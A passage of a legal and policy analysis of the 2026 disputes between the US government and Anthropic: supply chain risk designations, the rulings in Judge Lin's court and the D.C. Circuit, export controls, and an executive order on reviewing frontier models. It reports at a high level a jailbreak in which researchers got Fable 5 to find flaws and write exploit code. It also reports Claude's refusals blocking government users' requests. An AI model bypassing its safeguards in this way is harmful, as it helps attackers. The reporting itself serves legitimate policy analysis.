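The lists of verbs are otherwise almost the same, and both begin with sabotage. Because "or otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious tampering, a reader could reasonably take it to mean manipulation of a similar kind. FASCSA also gives the supplier more protection by normally requiring a warning. Under either statute, the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

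Section 3252 limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued early on that Anthropic had several ways around that limit. In the end, the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. She noted that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company. The government appealed a week later but did not seek an emergency stay, so her injunction remained in force until her final ruling on August 27.

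Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a position in a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this argument because Dario Amodei had also argued for limits on military AI in an essay, an interview and a public statement. She held that speech on a matter of such public importance does not lose protection just because the matter also comes up in contract talks.

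Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words in assessing their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's risk level had gone up partly because of its dealings with the press.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its best argument was probably that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the measures came only after he rejected the clause. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no record of anyone raising a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

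Lin also inferred that accepting the clause would not have saved the company, because the government had argued in a filing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. That inference seems less convincing, since a signed agreement might have restored some of the Department's trust. Michael's memorandum is much harder for the government to explain away.

Lin then considered whether the government had acted as a customer or as a sovereign. Courts allow the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of other citizens, and they weigh its interests as an employer or buyer against the speaker's rights. Government lawyers wanted this more lenient test, which comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that it did not apply because a permanent government-wide ban and a secondary boycott were exercises of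 "sovereign power, not contractual power". A customer can stop buying from a supplier but cannot order others to stop. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under the lenient test.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

**Due process.** Lin found that the Department had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work without first letting it respond. The government can sometimes skip that step in an emergency, but she found no emergency. She also thought a hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would tamper with a deployed model, which it cannot do. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael still thought it likely that Anthropic would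 "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. The Department tests every new version and decides whether to install it, so Lin saw no reason for haste over that risk either.

The secondary boycott was the easiest issue because government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. They argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote, but Lin read his words literally. Several law firms had already warned contractors about the order, and the Department could enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

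She also held the Section 3252 designation unlawful. She read the statute as targeting covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking hard questions or being stubborn about a contract. The Department had also broken procedural rules. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

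Lin found further signs of pretext in the government's later conduct. Michael kept negotiating after the determination. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began to deploy it.

Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that the company had not developed this argument enough to win, since it offered little more than passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's power over spending. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic a hearing. A similar order given for a better reason and with proper procedure might be upheld.

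Nor did she require anyone to buy Claude. Her ruling lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The America First Policy Institute, which had supported the government in the appeals court, objected the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer agreed that national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This concern applies even if Anthropic is not a saboteur, and it became central to the other case.

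### The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to the Department from the start. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic, however, told Lin's court that the measures as a whole could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. Not all of that loss would have come from the FASCSA designation, since the president's order and the secondary boycott were much broader.

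The panel heard arguments on May 19. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Department had needed to act fast. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a department that distrusts a model can stop doing business with the company, a less intrusive measure of the kind Congress requires agencies to consider (both reported in Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

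In early June, the Department rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Anthropic complained that it learned of the rejection too late, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that FASCSA covers. The main facts he cited were that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, that those restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users, and that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

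To apply the statute to these facts, the majority had to decide whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. It concluded that it does not, saying that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from an industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the key definitions. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a lab that trains a model to decline certain tasks controls the model's design and denies the customer some uses of it, so the lab can pose a supply chain risk even if it does this openly and for admirable reasons.

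This reading has some merit. The statute applies "maliciously" to only one of the acts it lists, introducing unwanted functions, and the word would be unnecessary if every act on the list already required malice. The reading also makes practical sense to a commander, who faces the same problem whether an enemy or a conscientious supplier causes a system to fail.

In her dissent, Henderson argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to deal with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, which had put its restrictions in a contract and argued about them for months, had deceived nobody. She wrote that under the majority's "sterilized definition", a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing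 En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The definition seems too broad. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and the Department let OpenAI keep control of its safeguards. If declining to allow a use is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the Department's other AI suppliers probably qualify too. An agency would still have to find that excluding them was necessary, but the majority said courts owe "more deference" on national security judgments, so that requirement may do little to restrain a determined secretary.

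### Where the two courts disagree

The different wording of the statutes explains much of the split. Lin could say that Anthropic was not "an adversary" engaged in covert subversion, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to find that it was one. But the courts also disagreed on points that did not depend on the wording.

Lin and Katsas read the same incident in opposite ways. The overseas dispute that Katsas cited appears to be the one in Michael's memorandum, which began when an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Katsas emphasized the uncertainty that remained. Both accounts could be accurate, since a commander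 who is reassured after the fact still doesn't know whether the question will come up again.

The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin distinguished Anthropic's contractual limits from the CDC's trouble with the commercial version of Claude, while the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's training and the contract as parts of one system of restrictions. Training matters to a buyer, but if built-in refusals were the real danger, the Department chose a poor way to address them by demanding new contract terms.

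The two rulings are hardest to reconcile on retaliation. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The rulings would perhaps be consistent if the boycott punished Anthropic's speech while the exclusion responded to its refusal. But Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the FASCSA one. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court, like Lin, relied largely on an under secretary's memorandum to describe the Department's reasons.

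On due process, the majority was satisfied that the Department notified Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and then gave it a fair chance to respond. FASCSA allows this order when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Lin had relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision in *Hesai*, issued on August 18, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from a Chinese technology company before labeling it a "Chinese military company". An American company that had worked on classified projects got less of a hearing than a Chinese one, though the urgency exception may account for the difference. The urgency is debatable. The Department gave itself six months to stop using Claude, but it was also fighting a war, and replacing a tool that people depend on takes time even when there is good reason to hurry.

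### What remains in force

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review FASCSA exclusions, so Lin could not have set Anthropic's aside. The D.C. Circuit did not review the Section 3252 designation, the president's order or the secondary boycott. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's appeal from her March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, pending the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

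So the imaginary radar company's programmers may not use Claude on the Navy's code, but the company can keep the chatbot in its boat shop. The National Endowment for the Arts may use Claude for its website or choose something else. The Department of War may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it without having to defend the designation that Lin struck down.

Contractors may be more cautious than that. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that companies assess whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely. A company with a large defense business and a small chatbot might well decide that tracking where it uses Claude is not worth the trouble. If enough companies dropped Anthropic's products, Anthropic would suffer part of the boycott that Lin had declared illegal, even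 without a government order.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or en banc (before all the court's active judges). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

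The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the direct conflict over retaliation make this case a plausible candidate for full-court review. No later ruling on the petition is known.

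### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether AI companies may limit how the government uses their products. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue publicly for its limits and to receive a fair process, but did not say that the Department had to accept those limits. The D.C. Circuit let the Department exclude a company over such limits, but did not hold that the limits were illegal or that Anthropic had to sell without them. Neither court had to rule on Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, because he never carried it out.

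A lab can therefore still write limits into a contract, and the government can refuse to sign it. But after the D.C. Circuit's decision, a lab that refuses the Department of War's terms risks losing the business of both the Department and every contractor that would have used its model on military work. Other agencies could try the same thing, since FASCSA is not confined to the Department of War. They would have to make the same written findings, but on the majority's reading they would not need to show that the lab intended any harm.

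## The state as gatekeeper: release approval and export controls

The supply chain designation kept Claude out of the military's systems, but ordinary customers could still use it. During the same spring and summer, other parts of the government gained influence, without any new statute, over whether those customers could get the newest models. Their involvement began with worry about one model's skill at hacking.

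### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, attributed that decision to the model's ability to expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. A hospital's engineers could use such a model to find and close a hole in their records system, but an extortion gang could use it to find the same hole first. Anthropic let a limited group of organizations use the model for defense through Project Glasswing.

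By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for early government access to new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not have the power to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its testing center, CAISI, already had a partnership with Anthropic.

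President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in May but postponed it after companies complained of overregulation. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model. The version he signed cut that to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), appeared on June 5.

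Section 3 sets up the review. Several agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

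The same agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model is covered, to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days, and to work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The text does not require developers to share advanced models with the government before public release. It describes what they "would be able to" do. Some reports nevertheless describe sharing as a duty. CGTN, for instance, wrote that developers "will share" the models.

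The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts tend to get this wrong too, describing the 30 days as a window before public release. A lab that followed the whole path would show its model to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

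Under clause 3(c), the most quoted, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but adds that a government test for dangerous capability is just what a mandatory system would need.

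Section 3(c) stops officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a license, but not from using powers they already had. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give each department, and it denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. So Commerce did not violate the order when it turned to export control law ten days later, and Anthropic could not have sued under 3(c).

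### Fable 5 and the letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

CEPA, a think tank, describes Fable 5 as a model that the government reviewed and cleared before launch. Anthropic reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent weeks trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, but it does not mention any clearance. The framework did not exist yet, so it is unclear which official could have cleared the model.

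Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the launch to fail. The government received a report of the finding.

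On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice," to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter and reports that Lutnick cited legal authority but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

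Officials gave their reasons to reporters instead. One told Axios that another company claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not paused the release when the administration asked it to (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

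The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a different reason from the jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic could block a single technique, but if government computers were not ready for a model this capable, better safeguards would solve only part of the problem.

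Anthropic responded the same night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard were applied to everyone. It also denied having received any disclosure of a jailbreak that led to harm, which is difficult to reconcile with Sacks's claim that it had refused to fix a serious one.

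After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that each of eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but they are more specific than anything the government has made public about its side of the case.

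Even if the particular flaws were trivial, the government could reasonably have worried about what the next bypass would unlock. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so anyone who removes them entirely gets Mythos 5. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so a minor jailbreak gets the user only something harmless. It concedes that someone will probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. At the end of June, no tester had found one for Fable 5.

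### Why a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic turned both off for Americans too because it could not reliably tell which users were American.

An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality or permanent residence. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, whom the rules treat as a foreign person unless she has permanent residence. Many people also use Claude through an employer's account or a cloud provider, in which case Anthropic may know little about them. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have asked users for passports, as banks do. But the order took effect immediately, on a Friday evening, and any mistake could have brought penalties. Anthropic says it had deployed the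 model covered by the order to hundreds of millions of people.

The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted that such controls could keep a model away from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

The shutdown seems to have suited the administration, which had wanted the release paused. Export law gives Commerce no general power to take a product away from Americans, and it had that effect here only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If a lab learns to check nationality quickly, a letter like Lutnick's would leave its American customers online, and the government would need another way to stop a domestic release.

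### How the suspension ended

Commerce relented in two steps, after daily talks with the company. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex to his letter. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and found the safeguards appropriate. In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. The letter did not elaborate, so the important word, "releases", could mean anything from advance notice to a veto.

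On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Rasser dates Fable 5's return to June 30, but Anthropic restored public access on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to warn the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments.

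In a post on X quoted by CyberScoop, Lutnick said the outcome came from working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", language a licensing authority would use. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the settlement left no published standard for what had triggered the controls or what had satisfied the government.

### OpenAI's twelve days

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Commerce partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but after showing officials its plans and the model's capabilities, it started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman introduced the change with the words "Bad news". OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire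 to Licensing*, 2026).

It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved". If officials only received the list, OpenAI controlled its own early release, but if they could remove names, they were deciding which private companies got a commercial advantage.

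On July 8, the administration cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, Axios reported at the time. The general public had waited twelve days for the model.

OpenAI's experience weakens but does not rule out the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that some people suspected this in June because of the Department of War's earlier designation. Two weeks later, the government was also holding back OpenAI, with which it was on good terms. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic was threatened with penalties in a letter sent after its launch. If the administration's account is right, it treated Anthropic differently because the company had already turned down a request.

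### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its AI model evaluation framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with staff from selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only such companies would know the details.

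Even the companies that commented on a draft have to rely largely on memory for the final document, because officials did not let anyone photograph or scan it at the August meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the document contained no process for telling the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased advanced models. By then, one such incident, a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, had made the omission conspicuous.

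Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Companies may submit covered models for review under agreed security terms. Open-weight models are exempt, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

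Order 14409 did not make that exemption. Its test depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone can download it. The practical case for the exemption is that nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, an AI adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But it is odd that Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, would escape review because it is open-weight, while Fable 5 would presumably qualify for it.

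Secrecy may also keep some American companies from volunteering. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that firms that missed the briefing might stay out because they know too little about the process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Their models are exempt, but developers who have not seen the text cannot be sure where the exemption ends. In September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework.

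The framework was still unpublished on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders currently have no public rules against which to check a lab's model launch.

### Is a chatbot's reply an export?

Much of the pressure on labs to cooperate comes from Commerce's ability to repeat what it did in June, so it matters whether Commerce acted lawfully.

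The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Export Administration Regulations. These govern what Americans may send abroad, including technical information as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". BIS can also privately notify a company that it now needs a license, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It has regularly sent these letters to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers.

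Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had ever been the basis for a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm did think that the models' reported hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But that worry does not obviously extend to ordinary foreign users, such as a nurse in Toronto.

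The harder question is what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Claude. There are three candidates.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, fit export control law best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration briefly put some weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned that rule in 2025. Customers never receive Fable 5's weights, however. They send prompts over the internet to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and return answers. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

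The models' answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. Lutnick's letter did not separate such answers from ones that would not qualify, such as a dinner recipe. It restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown noted that it identified no controlled items that the models would help anyone develop or use.

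That leaves access itself, which is what the letter restricted. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website.

The government's best reply is that enough access to a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. On that reasoning, the chance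 that someone will reconstruct a technology does not make every use of it a release. The comparison is persuasive, although the regulations make that exception expressly and have nothing comparable for AI models.

The same essay raises another possible defense for Anthropic, an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. That defense seems weaker, because it is hard to argue that Anthropic has disseminated Fable 5's software if users never receive it.

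In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign access to American technology over the internet. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Together with BIS's own opinions, the bill makes the government's position look strained, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, but writers who had the text were more skeptical.

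On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The case might have settled whether the directive was legal, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A judge could easily find that there was nothing left to decide, which would leave the legal question open until Commerce issued another directive.

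### The parts of a license

Whether these controls amount to licensing depends partly on how licensing is defined. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States, for example, must apply to the Food and Drug Administration and meet a legal standard. The agency approves or refuses the application, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. Selling without approval brings penalties. The government's controls on AI have some of these features.

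| | Export controls of June | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None published | None published | A classified test of hacking ability; no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" |
| Application | Required before any export | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model | Voluntary, for closed models |
| Decision | Commerce, by private letter | The administration, on July 8 | The NSA director decides which models count; no power to refuse a release is known |
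| Penalty | Financial and civil penalties | None stated | None known |
| Appeal | Narrow | None known | None known |

The June controls come closest to a license. They included an application process, but the dispute ended in negotiation. That may have helped Anthropic, because the Defense Department is one of the agencies that normally review export applications, and the company would have needed a favorable review from a department it was suing.

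The export regulations also generally let a company appeal the bureau's actions to the BIS under secretary, but here he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the decision was unreasonable.

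The missing standard is probably the most serious gap. Without one, a lab cannot know whether its model will pass, and an outsider cannot tell whether officials are treating two labs alike. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category of the control list to publish the technical features that concern it, which would give every developer the same threshold. Officials could also describe the kind of harm that would stop a release without publishing the test questions. Keeping the benchmarks themselves classified makes some sense, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers and labs could train their models to do well on it.

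### Voluntary, with "tools at our disposal"

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that several steps together let the president set the standards for new models, decide who gets them early and choose when the public may have them. He thinks OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to a president doing so in secret and without authority from Congress. He argues that this would also make it easy to favor political allies.

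People well to Conner's right agree with his description. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same complaint about the executive order, which its author had criticized on these grounds since Trump signed it.

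The administration's case for the word "voluntary" rests first on the text of Order 14409, which does not require a lab to submit anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Sacks had pressed for the clause disclaiming licenses because he feared that the biggest labs would capture a licensing regime and use it against smaller rivals. On the administration's view, the June controls were a separate response to a specific danger and ended once Anthropic had dealt with it. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no one is known to have been penalized for staying out of the framework.

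Officials have directly linked the June order's voluntary process to export controls. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that labs now understood it could use them on anyone who skipped the process (S&P Global, 2026).

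Those tools also involve little process. Kessler said no other department had to sign off on the letter to Anthropic. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, a job he assigned to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either CAISI changed its mind after June 12 or someone at Commerce gave more weight to other evidence, but the public record does not show which.

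"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Officials decided when the public could use the two labs' newest models, and at least one lab faced penalties if it released its model without their approval. It is less certain that the term describes a lasting system. There were only two cases, a few weeks apart and both during the initial alarm over Mythos, and the legal tool behind them might not survive a lawsuit. A lab could ignore the framework and face no consequences, but it would be taking that risk with a model that may have been very expensive to train.

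Anthropic wants the government to keep this role. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also argued that the government should be able to block a model found to pose unacceptable risks. In its June 12 statement, the company repeated that officials should have this power under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler expects more rules on model releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

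## The state as commander: compelling or owning a lab

Commerce's June letter could stop Anthropic from supplying a model, but no export control could have compelled the company to supply one. The closest thing the government has to that power is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War.

### How the Act works

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) groups the surviving powers of the Defense Production Act under three titles. Title I lets the president put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's and allocate goods and services. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production of things the military needs. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to gather information from industry.

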